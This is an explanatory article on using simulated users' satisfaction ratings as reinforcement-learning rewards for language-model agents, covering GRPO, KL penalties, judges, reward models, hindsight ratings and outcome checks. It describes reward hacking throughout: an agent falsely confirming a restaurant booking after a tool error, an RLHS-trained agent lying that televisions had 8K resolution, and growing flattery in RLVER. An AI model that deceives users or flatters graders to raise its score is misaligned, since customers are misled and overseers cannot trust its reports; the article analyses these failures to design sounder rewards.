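# Using simulated users' satisfaction scores as training rewards: how to design the reward and how it fails

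## How an agent is trained on simulated conversations

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model answers a person's messages and uses software tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, on that person's behalf. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. They let the model act, score what it did, and adjust its parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. During this training, a second language model, called the simulated user, plays a person with a character and a goal. The score often reflects how satisfied that person seems.

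### From a profile to an update

For example, an assistant that books restaurant tables sends a booking tool the restaurant's name, a date, a time and a party size, and the tool returns either a confirmation number or an error. The customer sees the assistant's messages but not its exchanges with the tool.

The training program first draws a profile and a goal from a stock of tasks. For example, the profile might describe a brisk woman arranging her father's birthday, and her goal might be to book a table for six on Friday at 7:30 pm, with a note to the kitchen about a nut allergy. The program puts this text in the simulated user's instructions, and the simulated user writes the opening message. The agent never sees the text, so it can tell the kitchen about the allergy only if the simulated user mentions it or the agent asks.

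Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) print the instructions they used for customer-service tasks in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. The simulated user must write one short message at a time, reveal only what is needed at that point, invent nothing beyond its brief, and end the conversation once the goal is met. With each message it also fills in private fields that the agent doesn't see, including a recap of the goal, a list of facts it hasn't yet revealed, and a label for its strategy, such as confirming or challenging a proposal. The program also removes tool names, arguments and results from what the simulated user receives. Our birthday organiser, like a real one on the telephone, therefore has to rely on what the agent says to know whether a table exists.

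The agent and the simulated user then alternate. Each exchange is a turn, and the agent may call its tool several times within a turn before it replies. The conversation ends when the simulated user closes it or when it reaches a turn limit. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a framework of eight training environments, sets this limit at sixteen turns. A grader scores the conversation, and the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to produce the words it used in well-scored conversations and less likely to produce those it used in badly scored ones.

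This update normally uses only the agent's own words. *MIMESIS* (2026) keeps user messages and tool outputs in the history on which the agent bases its replies, but excludes them from the training objective so that the agent doesn't also learn to write like its customers. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a recommender, uses one model for both the recommender and the user, and the update applies to both roles. This avoids the need for a second model, but also pushes the simulated user towards whatever makes a recommendation succeed.

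A round is one cycle of gathering conversations, scoring them and updating the agent. Zhao and colleagues drew 16 tasks per round and ran 8 conversations on each. Over 120 rounds, they used 15,360 conversations to train one agent.

### Graders

A grader is whatever assigns the score. It can be the simulated user, as in RLVER, a 2025 training method whose simulated users report an emotion level. It can also be a judge, a language model outside the conversation that is prompted with what to look for and gives a reply or a whole conversation a number. Or it can be a reward model, which needs no such prompt because developers have trained it on people's preferences or reactions to predict how much people will like a reply.

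Reward models typically learn from comparisons. A person reads two replies to the same message, A and B, and marks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores goes back to a paper on paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If a reply that confirms the table and mentions the allergy scores 2, and a bare "Done" scores 1, the formula predicts that people prefer the fuller reply 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. A score of 9 from such a model is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other replies to the same message.

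An outcome check is a program that tests whether the agent did the task, without using anyone's opinion. For example, it might check whether the database now holds a booking for six people on Friday at half past seven.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The training algorithm has to compare each score with the score expected for that task, since some customers are easier to please than others. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the agent, to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces that network with an average. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the mean score serves as the expected score. In its simplest form, the advantage of an attempt is its score minus the group mean. ("Policy" in both names means the agent, seen as a rule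 that assigns probabilities to possible replies.)

Suppose the agent holds four conversations with the birthday organiser and the rewards are 9, 9, 5 and 4. The mean is 6.75, and the advantages are +2.25, +2.25, −1.75 and −2.75. The algorithm now raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in the first two conversations, and lowers it for the other two, most strongly for the last. A cap limits how far one update can go. For each token the algorithm computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

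min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the advantage and clip holds ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a token in a well-scored conversation gains nothing further once its probability has risen by a fifth.

All of an agent's tokens in a conversation share one advantage. As *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a turn in which the agent asks for a missing date therefore gets the same credit as a turn in which it repeats a failed search.

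The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example that is about 2.28, and the advantages become +0.99, +0.99, −0.77 and −1.21. If the four rewards were instead 7.2, 7.2, 6.8 and 6.7, their spread would be a tenth as large, but the advantages after division would be the same, even though half a point on a ten-point scale may be only noise in the grader. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the resulting bias, which gives extra weight to tasks whose rewards hardly vary, and proposed dropping the division. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open models, dropped it because its rewards were noisy. In a group of sixteen, a lone success would receive an advantage of +3.75 whether it beat the failures by a full point or by a tenth of one. There is less direct evidence on whether dropping the division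 improves training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the two versions in a diagnostic run, and the one without division improved faster and peaked higher. The paper adds that the division is often reasonable for plain pass-or-fail rewards.

Some implementations compare each attempt's score with the average of the other attempts' scores, rather than the average of the whole group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this only multiplies every advantage by a constant, which is 4/3 for a group of four.

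When all attempts at a task receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. This happens often with outcome checks. When Zhao and colleagues trained an agent of 8 billion parameters using checks that returned 0 or 1, all attempts succeeded or all failed in 39% of groups. For an agent of 14 billion parameters, the figure was 31%. A satisfaction score on a ten-point scale should produce fewer ties, which is a large part of its appeal.

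### KL distance

Many updates in the same direction can carry the agent a long way from the model it started as. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here called KL distance. Write π for the trained agent and π₀ for the starting model. Then

KL(π, π₀) = average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)], over replies y drawn from π.

The distance is zero if the agent has not changed, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the starting model opened half its conversations with a greeting and half with a question, and the trained agent opens 90% with a greeting and 10% with a question, the distance is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

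Developers often subtract a multiple β of this distance from the objective, so that the agent moves away from the starting model only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. DeepSeekMath set β at 0.04, Zhao and colleagues set it at 0.001, and Qian and colleagues left the term out to encourage exploration. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty is useful with a reward model, which learns from the starting model's text and is accurate on similar text. The penalty can be dropped when a fixed rule checks success, because the rule stays equally accurate as the agent changes. This reasoning supports Qian and colleagues' choice, since most of their environments track success by rule, but it would not support dropping the penalty when the reward is a reward model's estimate of customer satisfaction.

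### Why developers simulate the user

In one training run, Zhao and colleagues' smaller agent held 15,360 conversations, containing about 145,000 exchanges. At a minute per exchange, a person would need about 2,400 hours to play the user. Records of old conversations can't replace the user, because they contain customers' replies to an earlier agent, and the agent in training soon writes different messages. Simulated users also protect real customers from the mistakes an agent makes early in training, such as booking the wrong night or inventing a confirmation number.

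Qian and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open model, to simulate users during training because stronger models were too expensive. Training with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally gave better results, but GPT-4o also simulated the user in the evaluation, which may explain some of the difference.

Training dialogue systems on simulated users predates large language models. In the 1990s researchers built telephone systems that gave out flight and train information, but tuning them took more calls than they could collect. In 1997 Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini described a simulated caller that chose each response at random, with probabilities that depended on what the system had just asked. In 2007 Jost Schatzmann and colleagues at Cambridge gave the simulated caller a goal and an agenda of things still to say. Other researchers worked on estimating satisfaction. In their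 1997 PARADISE framework, Marilyn Walker and colleagues modelled callers' questionnaire ratings as a weighted sum of task success and penalties for factors such as call length, which made it possible to estimate satisfaction for unrated calls. By 2017 Stefan Ultes and colleagues were using estimated satisfaction as the reward.

The method works when language models play both the agent and the user, at least as measured by task completion. Bao and colleagues used GRPO to train agents to book restaurants, hotels and trains through software tools, with an outcome check as the reward. Training raised task completion from 49.0% to 74.9% for a 2-billion-parameter agent and from 77.3% to 85.5% for a 4-billion-parameter agent. However, their simulated user stated every detail clearly. When they gave each of its sentences a 40% chance of being replaced by a note that it was inaudible, the trained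 agents' completion rates fell to 63.7% and 74.6%. Training with these gaps from the start did not reliably help.

How well these agents perform with real people is less settled. Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with human participants in two guessing games. In one game, their 4-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 because people gave fuller hints than GPT-4o did. By contrast, in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulated environments, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that agents succeeded much less often when a user model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced a prompted GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because customers are frequently less helpful than people who have agreed to play a game.

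### The score and the good it stands for

Return to the four conversations with the birthday organiser, and suppose that this is what lay behind the scores.

| What happened | Satisfaction score | Advantage | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent booked the table and passed on the allergy | 9 | +2.25 | 1 |
| The tool returned an error; the agent announced a booking | 9 | +2.25 | 0 |
| The agent booked the table after many needless questions | 5 | −1.75 | 1 |
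| The tool returned an error; the agent admitted it | 4 | −2.75 | 0 |

GRPO reinforces the false confirmation exactly as much as the real booking and discourages the honest report most. This happens even though every component is working correctly, because the simulated user could not see the tool and fairly rated what it could see.

The usefulness of a simulated user's reactions as a reward therefore depends heavily on how much of the agent's work the user can see. Zhao and colleagues supplemented an outcome check with a small reward for these reactions, positive when the user confirmed or supplied what the agent had asked for and negative when the user objected or was confused. Success across nine test domains rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller agent and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger. The gains were greatest in telecom support, where users try each fix on their own phones and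 report what happened; on one such benchmark the larger agent rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. On two retail benchmarks the same agent got slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are less informative when progress happens inside tools. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results, and table-booking would resemble retail in this respect. They also acknowledge that a user may object to a correct refusal, and that the agent may be rewarded for an unnecessary question because the user answered it.

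The outcome check judges the second and third conversations more accurately. But it gives both the lie and the admission a zero, even though a customer who knows she has no table can call another restaurant. Most people would rank the four conversations, from best to worst, as first, third, fourth, second, and neither column produces that order. Developers can't directly measure true quality, meaning how well the agent served the person, during training, so they use proxies. A proxy is useful as long as it ranks conversations roughly as true quality would.

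It helps to have more than one source of feedback. In SimRec, the simulated user reacts to a recommendation without knowing which items count as correct, and the environment checks the item separately, so disagreements between the two can be detected. This is not possible when the same simulated user or judge supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. Li and colleagues warn that a reported improvement may then reflect agreement with the evaluator rather than with real users. The birthday organiser's agent would pass that kind of evaluation. Over many rounds of training, its average score could keep rising while fewer of its customers had a table, a stage that researchers call over-optimisation.

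## Choosing who gives the score and what it measures

The first thing to decide is what the grader can see, because an agent that claims to have made bookings it never made will earn high rewards only if the grader can't see the booking system. When the rating happens also matters, because a customer who rates the agent before going to the restaurant doesn't know what she will find there. Grading also costs money, since every training conversation needs a reward.

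### The simulated user's own rating

The simulated user is usually the easiest source of a score because it has already read the conversation to take part in it. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used its scores to train a small open model to comfort people. They took their simulated user from SAGE, a benchmark of how well language models handle emotional conversations, and turned the benchmark into a training environment.

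Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal and one of eight hidden intentions. For example, she may want to hear that she was not at fault, to receive sincere praise for what she did, or to get help working out what to learn from it. The background story also specifies which kinds of reply will improve or worsen her mood. After each of the agent's replies, the model playing the user reasons about how the reply would make her feel, raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes her next message to match her mood. She ends the conversation if the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 85 gets a reward of 0.85, regardless of how the score changed along the way.

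Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. With PPO and an instruction to write out private thoughts before every reply, its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. With GRPO and the same instruction, the average score reached 72.0. Scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed.

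Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" and argue that they avoid reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting a weakness in the grader. They point out that the simulated user gives a written reason for every change of mood, whereas a reward model outputs only a number. They add that the simulated users' goals differ so much that no single trick should work on all of them, and that the trained agents did not earn their scores simply by writing longer replies.

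These points are worth something, but less than the word "verifiable" suggests. In mathematics, a program can verify an answer because a correct one exists to compare it with. A person can read the stated reason for a change of mood, but has nothing to compare it with. The figures on length rule out padding and leave other tricks open. During training the agent praised users and voiced empathy more and more often, while its advice remained rare. Growing empathy would look like this, and so would growing flattery, since a user who wants to hear that she was blameless will cheer up when the agent agrees, whether or not she was. (The section on flattery returns to RLVER's mix of users.)

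The headline test can't show which of these two readings is right, because it has the weakness that Li and colleagues warned of. DeepSeek-V3 played and scored the users in both training and testing, and the test users had the same eight hidden intentions with new stories around them. Wang and colleagues note that SAGE scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. But that evidence predates their training and comes from models that had not been trained on the score, so the correlation may not hold for models that have.

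Two further tests suggest that part of the gain carries over. In small talk with simulated users who had other aims, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, a gain of 24 points, compared with 66 on the main test. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulated user that hides its intention and responds well only to replies that address it. The best agent scored 59.6 with this user, 20 points lower than with the ordinary one, which may respond well to general encouragement even when the encouragement misses its goal.

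An agent trained with the stricter user did worse on that user's version of the test than an agent trained with the easier one, scoring 44.7 against 59.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that a strict user gives a weak model too little to learn from, which is plausible if nearly every attempt scores close to zero. For a model that starts at 13 points out of 100, a strict user may be more useful for testing than for training.

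### A rating before each message

RLVER's simulated user is a general-purpose model following a prompt. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to play users and rate the agent during the conversation. They started from the premise that people rarely say what they think of a reply. In 238,636 turns from real conversations with ChatGPT, users criticised the assistant in 14% and praised it in just over 1%. Someone who gets a poor answer often rephrases the question, so their dissatisfaction may not be clear from the message alone.

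Before each message after the first, the simulated user writes a hidden note, which Naous and colleagues call a latent evaluation state. It contains a private thought about the assistant's latest reply, a rating from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect), a judgment of whether the assistant followed the instruction, a label for the user's next reaction (critique, praise or neutral), and a few words of feedback if that reaction is not neutral. In one example, a user wants help with a browser extension and the assistant misunderstands his set-up. The note records the misunderstanding and a rating of 2, but the message the assistant receives says only "try something different".

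If c is the conversation so far, z the hidden note and u the next message, the simulated user is a model of

P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) × P(u | z, c).

The simulated user evaluates the agent before writing its message, and the message depends on that evaluation, so an agent that earns a 2 then faces a customer who behaves like someone who would give a 2. Naous and colleagues limit the private thought to things a user could notice, such as a wrong format or an ignored instruction, and exclude judgements that require knowledge the user lacks. This makes the rating more realistic, but it also means the rating can't reflect errors the user has no way to detect, such as the birthday organiser's invented confirmation number.

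The conversation logs contain no ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. The simulated users, built on Google's open Gemma 3 models, learned from its estimates of how satisfied people had been. A later section covers how closely the simulated users' ratings agree with those of real people.

To test the simulated user's ratings as a reward, Naous and colleagues trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO to maximise its average rating over the turns of a conversation. In parallel runs, they replaced the simulated user's ratings with those of an outside judge, a 14-billion-parameter model that rated every turn. They then gave each agent 1,024 tasks from a separate benchmark. Each task had a checklist of ten to twelve requirements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro counted how many the agent's reply met.

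| Simulated user (4 billion parameters) | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Computation for training (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | None | 28.8% | None |
| Prompted to play a user | Outside judge | 39.8% | 5.26 × 10¹⁹ |
| Prompted to play a user | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.10 × 10¹⁹ |
| Trained with latent evaluation states | Outside judge | 41.1% | 5.48 × 10¹⁹ |
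| Trained with latent evaluation states | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 × 10¹⁹ |

The clearest result is that removing the judge cut computation by 55%, because the simulated user produces its rating in the same pass as its next message and no larger model has to reread the conversation. The differences in quality are much less certain. With the trained simulated user, using its own ratings beat using the judge's by about a third of a point, which is less than the spread between repeated samples from the same agent. Even a simulated user that was only prompted, not trained, brought most of the improvement.

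The checklist result is better evidence than RLVER's main test, because a checklist of concrete requirements differs from the satisfaction rating that the agent trained on. It isn't fully independent, because Gemini both supplied the ratings that the simulated user learned from and marked the checklists. The benchmark also scores only a single reply, so it can't show whether the agent got better at holding a conversation.

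Using one model as both user and grader involves a compromise. Of the versions Naous and colleagues trained, the one whose hidden note contained only the rating best matched when real users criticise the assistant, but it wrote the least lifelike messages. Adding the private thought and the other fields made the messages more realistic but the feedback somewhat less so.

### Using the reaction as advice

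*MIMESIS* also has a simulated user that writes private thoughts, but rewards the agent for completing the task. Its designers at Meta were mainly concerned that ordinary language models are too helpful to play customers well. On one set of customer-service tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, but 82% to 84% of the time when leading commercial models played the customer. The team therefore trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on human conversations, including some in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they took the reply. They also trained the models to reproduce thirteen awkward habits of real users, such as judging by criteria they never mention, changing the requirements halfway, and not cooperating when the agent asks for clarification.

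While the agent trains, the simulated user stays fixed. After a conversation, a separate coaching model reads one of the agent's replies, the thought it provoked and the user's next message, and writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent that has this note in front of it then computes how probable it finds each token of the original reply. With H for the conversation (including the tokens already written) and h for the note, the program calculates

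Δ = log π(token | H, h) − log π(token | H)

and gives the token the weight 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) in an extra training term, where β sets how sharply the weight responds. If β is 1, a token that the note makes twice as probable gets a weight of two thirds, and a token that the note leaves unchanged gets one half. The agent learns most from the parts of its reply that still look right in the light of the user's reaction. It never sees the notes once it is in service.

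The team tested agents across eight environments with nine simulated users that had not been used in training. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.1, those trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, and adding the coaching notes raised this to 31.1. All nine simulated users were language models, so it is unknown whether the gain holds with people. The design is attractive for anyone worried about flattery because a user's delighted thought adds no reward by itself, so charming the user is not enough to raise the task score. The notes could still push the agent towards pleasing people, since they are based on the thoughts of a user who was pleased or annoyed.

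### What an outside judge adds

A judge takes more compute than a simulated user's rating because it needs a separate reading of the conversation, often by a larger model. But developers can show a judge information that the simulated user must not see, such as the tool log. A simulated customer who could read the log would stop behaving like a customer. A judge with the log could detect that the agent announced a booking even though the booking tool had returned an error. If it also had the restaurant's rules, it could give credit for a correct refusal that the customer resented. A judge that reads only the visible messages can do neither, and it will rate a false confirmation as highly as the birthday organiser did.

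Naous and colleagues object that an outside judge may be poor at predicting how the user herself feels. They are right if that is the aim. But if the aim is to serve her well, a judge that has information about the failed booking gives a more useful rating, even if it is a less accurate prediction of her own.

Judges also need a certain competence, which limits how much money a smaller one can save. When Naous and colleagues tried a 3-billion-parameter judge from the same family as their larger one, the agent barely improved, so a small judge can waste a whole training run. Ratings from a prompted simulated user with 4 billion parameters worked well, but the two small models came from different families, so the comparison doesn't show that the user's role makes rating easier.

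### Reward models and the moment of rating

Collecting comparisons and training a reward model on them takes a lot of work up front, but afterwards each score takes only one pass through the model. Since the model learns to predict what raters preferred, it also learns their oversights. If raters compared two conversations without the tool log, they couldn't check whether the assistant had done what it said, and the model will favour a confident confirmation just as they did.

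The raters may lack the log, or they may be rating too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of timing in a simulated shop. The chatbot sees a table of three products with their prices and eight features each. The customer can't see the features, so she has to ask about what she needs, such as a television with 8K resolution. She then buys one product or leaves without buying. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, and its preferences provided about 10,000 training examples. They trained a reward model on these examples, then used PPO to train Llama-2-7b, an open model from 2023, against it.

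The simulated customer judged the service as soon as she had made her decision in one version, and only after learning whether the product met her requirement in the other. Liang and colleagues call the second version hindsight simulation. They measured her true benefit separately, as 0 if she bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked what she needed, and otherwise the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price she paid.

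| Training feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning the outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |

A satisfaction of 0.97 corresponds to about 4.9 on the original five-point scale. A mean benefit of −0.71 implies that at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement, since no other outcome scores below zero. The agent had learned to lie; for example, when asked about 8K resolution, which none of the products had, it claimed that two did. The agent trained with hindsight said that none did. Liang and colleagues found the same divergence between ratings and benefit when their agents recommended restaurants and online courses.

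Their explanation concerns what each rating averages over. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s the true situation (such as which televisions have 8K), and U(s) how well things turn out for her in that situation. An immediate rating reflects

the average of U(s), over situations s drawn from b(s | z),

where b is what she believes. The agent's words shape z, so it can raise the rating by making her beliefs rosier. A hindsight rating draws s from a separate model of the world, which hasn't read the agent's claims. Talking up the television no longer helps, because the claim doesn't change which television arrives.

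The world model can be mediocre, as long as the agent can't influence it. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the agent's own 7-billion-parameter model, the benefit fell only from +0.18 to +0.12. But the hindsight must reach far enough. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, looking N steps ahead leaves an error of at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ) times the range of a single step's reward. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 9 times that range without hindsight and about 1.1 times after twenty steps. A buyer can see a television's resolution on delivery, but the value of a course or of advice about a marriage may take years to emerge, and a simulation of those years would be mostly guesswork.

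Liang and colleagues also had 200 people shop with chatbots built on the newer Llama-3-8b. Each participant rated the service twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

| Measure in the human study | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
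| True benefit | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for choosing a grader because it shows that real people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. Replacing a simulated user with a human one would therefore not have exposed the problem. Participants chose from set questions and received prewritten replies, unlike in a free conversation. But this restriction applied to both chatbots, and the gap between their ratings was large once people knew the outcome.

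The same applies to the birthday organiser. If she rated the agent on Friday evening, after asking for her table at the door, the false confirmation would probably get the lowest rating of the four conversations, below the honest admission. But to simulate her Friday evening, the training program needs information about whether the table exists, and it could use that information to check the agent's claim directly.

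### Checking the outcome

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a widely used version of this check for simulated retail and airline customers. Each task lists the database changes a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, a program compares the agent's database with the one those changes produce. The agent can ask questions in any order and phrase them as it likes, because only the final state counts.

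One of their customers wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The reward is

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Both must hold for the agent to earn anything.

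Running this check takes almost no compute, but writing the tasks is slow because the customer's instructions have to allow exactly one correct final state. If they don't include a payment method, for instance, the customer may choose a card in one conversation and a voucher in the next, and the program will mark one of them wrong. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those on which the agent seldom or never succeeded. The final set has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, which is small for training.

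The check also passes some bad service. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database correct. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which uses the same kind of check, notes that such checks ignore efficiency and the quality of the interaction. An agent that is rude throughout therefore gets full marks if it makes the right change to the database.

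Checking the final database can also miss dishonesty. If the restaurant is full, the correct final database is unchanged, so an agent that falsely confirms a booking scores 1, just like an agent that admits it couldn't make one. Requiring certain words in the agent's messages fixes this only where the task's designer foresaw what the customer would need to hear.

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped even that requirement when training agents on the τ-bench tasks with GPT-4o as the customer. They found that having to mention the required information hindered the agents from learning to use the tools, so they gave a reward of 1 for leaving the database in the right state and 0 for anything else. On later versions of the benchmark, their 32-billion-parameter agent matched or beat larger open models of the time. They argue that such a reward limits reward hacking, because an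 agent can't raise its score through the format of its output or the syntax of its tool calls. The reward does prevent those shortcuts, but an agent that returned the bottle and never told the customer what she had saved would get the same reward as one that did.

An outcome check is still a strong choice when a task leaves a record, because the agent can't get the database into the right state just by sounding persuasive. The check doesn't cover how the agent treats the customer or what it tells her, so a grader has to read the conversation to judge those. Comforting someone leaves no record to check, so the designer can only choose which grader's opinion to use. The table lists the options.

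| Score | What the grader sees | When it rates | Main cost | What it misses | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user's rating | The messages, and its own goal and character | During or at the end of the conversation | Little beyond the simulation | Hidden failures; false claims that please | Manner and clarity; tasks whose results the user can see |
| Outside judge | Whatever the developer supplies, including tool logs and rules | After a turn or the whole conversation | A further reading by a capable model | Anything left out of its material; the user's private view | Honesty about tool results; correct refusals |
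| Reward model | The kind of text its raters compared | After a turn or the whole conversation | Collecting comparisons; cheap afterwards | What the raters overlooked | Large volumes of similar conversations |
| Hindsight rating | The messages and a simulated consequence | After the consequence | A world model and the facts it needs | Slow or unforeseeable consequences | Advice on which the user will act |
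| Outcome check | The final database, and sometimes required words | At the end | Writing tasks with one correct result | Manner, wasted time, consent, many lies | Bookings, returns and other recorded changes |

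## Turning scores into a reward

A grader may score every turn, and a developer may use more than one grader, but GRPO compares conversations using a single number for each. The formula that combines these scores can determine whether the agent learns to work quickly or to prolong the conversation, and whether a lie gets a higher reward than an admission of failure.

### Ratings from several turns

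Suppose the birthday organiser rates each turn from 1 to 10, and two different conversations get her the same table. In the first, the agent asks for all the details at once, which she rates 6, and then confirms the table, which she rates 9. In the second, it spreads the same questions over three turns before confirming, and she rates the four turns 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Rule | Two turns (6, 9) | Four turns (6, 7, 8, 9) | Habit it encourages |
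|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 30 | Prolonging the conversation |
| Mean | 7.5 | 7.5 | Adding pleasant turns and avoiding awkward ones |
| Final score | 9 | 9 | Ending well, at any length |
| Final score × 0.9 for each turn after the first | 8.1 | 6.6 | Ending well and soon |

Summing ratings like these is a poor choice because every extra turn raises the total. Even four turns rated 4 each would total 16, more than the two-turn booking earns.

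The conversations tie on the mean only because of these particular scores. If the agent adds a third turn to the short conversation, wishing the father a happy birthday, and the customer gives it a 9, the mean rises to 8. If the agent instead asks about allergies, and she finds the question tiresome and gives it a 5, the mean falls to 6.7, even though the question may be the most useful part of the conversation. Averaging is still common. Naous and colleagues trained their agent on its average rating, and *MUSE* (2026), which trains simulated users, also averages over turns.

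RLVER's final score avoids both problems, but it doesn't account for how long the user had to wait for her mood to improve. The discount does, by lowering the reward with each extra turn. At 0.9 per turn, an extra question increases the reward only if it raises the final rating by more than a ninth, so a question that lifts the rating from 8 to 8.5 lowers the reward. The discount also favours a quick false confirmation over a slow search for another free table, so a developer who uses it needs some other protection against lies.

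### Scoring progress

The sum goes wrong because it adds up levels of satisfaction. Adding up changes is safer. If s₀ is the customer's satisfaction at the start and s₁, s₂ and so on are her ratings after each turn, then

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_{T−1}) = s_T − s₀,

and padding gains nothing. Suppose she starts at 5. The changes are +1 and +3 in the short conversation and four times +1 in the long one, so both sum to 4. If each change also counts 0.9 times as much as it would have one turn earlier, the short conversation earns 3.7 and the long one 3.4.

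Qian and colleagues tested this kind of discounting in *UserRL*. They trained agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters on five environments and tested them on those five and three others. The environments give points for progress according to fixed rules, such as when the agent uncovers one of a traveller's preferences. These points are not satisfaction ratings, so the results apply to ratings only to the extent that ratings also track progress.

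They separately varied how to calculate the conversation's total score and how to spread credit over the turns. The total was either the plain sum of the conversation's points or the discounted sum. To spread credit, they gave all turns equal credit, credited each turn with the discounted points that followed it, or used a curve that maps each turn's points to a value between 0.5 and 1.

| Conversation score | Credit for each turn | Average result, 4 billion | Average result, 8 billion |
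|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Equal | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Discounted sum | Equal | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted sum | Its own and later points, discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Discounted sum | Its own points, on the curve | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Discounting the total raised the average by about 0.06 for both agents and made them quicker. On a measure that divides each point by one plus the number of the turn in which the agent earned it, the larger agent rose from 0.453 to 0.652. Most of the environments in the table count points without a discount, so the higher average also shows that the agent's success did not fall as it got quicker.

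Methods that gave turns different amounts of credit did no better than giving every turn equal credit. The crudest of them, which gave each turn only the points it earned itself, made training collapse because most turns earned zero. In a guessing game, for example, a question that rules out half the possible answers earns no points, even though the final guess depends on it.

The case for discounting is weaker in customer service. On the 165 tasks that Qian and colleagues adapted from τ-bench, the smaller agent rose from 13% to 20% with the discount (eleven more tasks), but the larger one fell from 21% to 18% (five fewer).

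### Credit for a single turn

Giving every turn equal credit ignores the difference between good and bad replies in the same conversation. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, a 2026 paper on training simulated users, uses the mean turn rating as the conversation's score but calculates a separate advantage for each turn. It subtracts the group's average conversation score from the turn's rating, then divides by the group's spread. The average of these advantages across a conversation equals the advantage that ordinary GRPO would give the whole conversation.

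In the two-turn booking, a group average of 7.5 would give the agent's confirmation +1.5 and its opening question −1.5. Training would then discourage the question that made the booking possible.

Crediting a turn with the change it brings about is one way round this. In *EIBench*, a set of 2,222 emotional scenarios, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the simulated user keep two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for how willing she is to trust the agent. The final state determines the conversation's reward. Each turn also gets a credit of

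½ × (fall in negative emotion) / 100 + ½ × (rise in trust) / 100,

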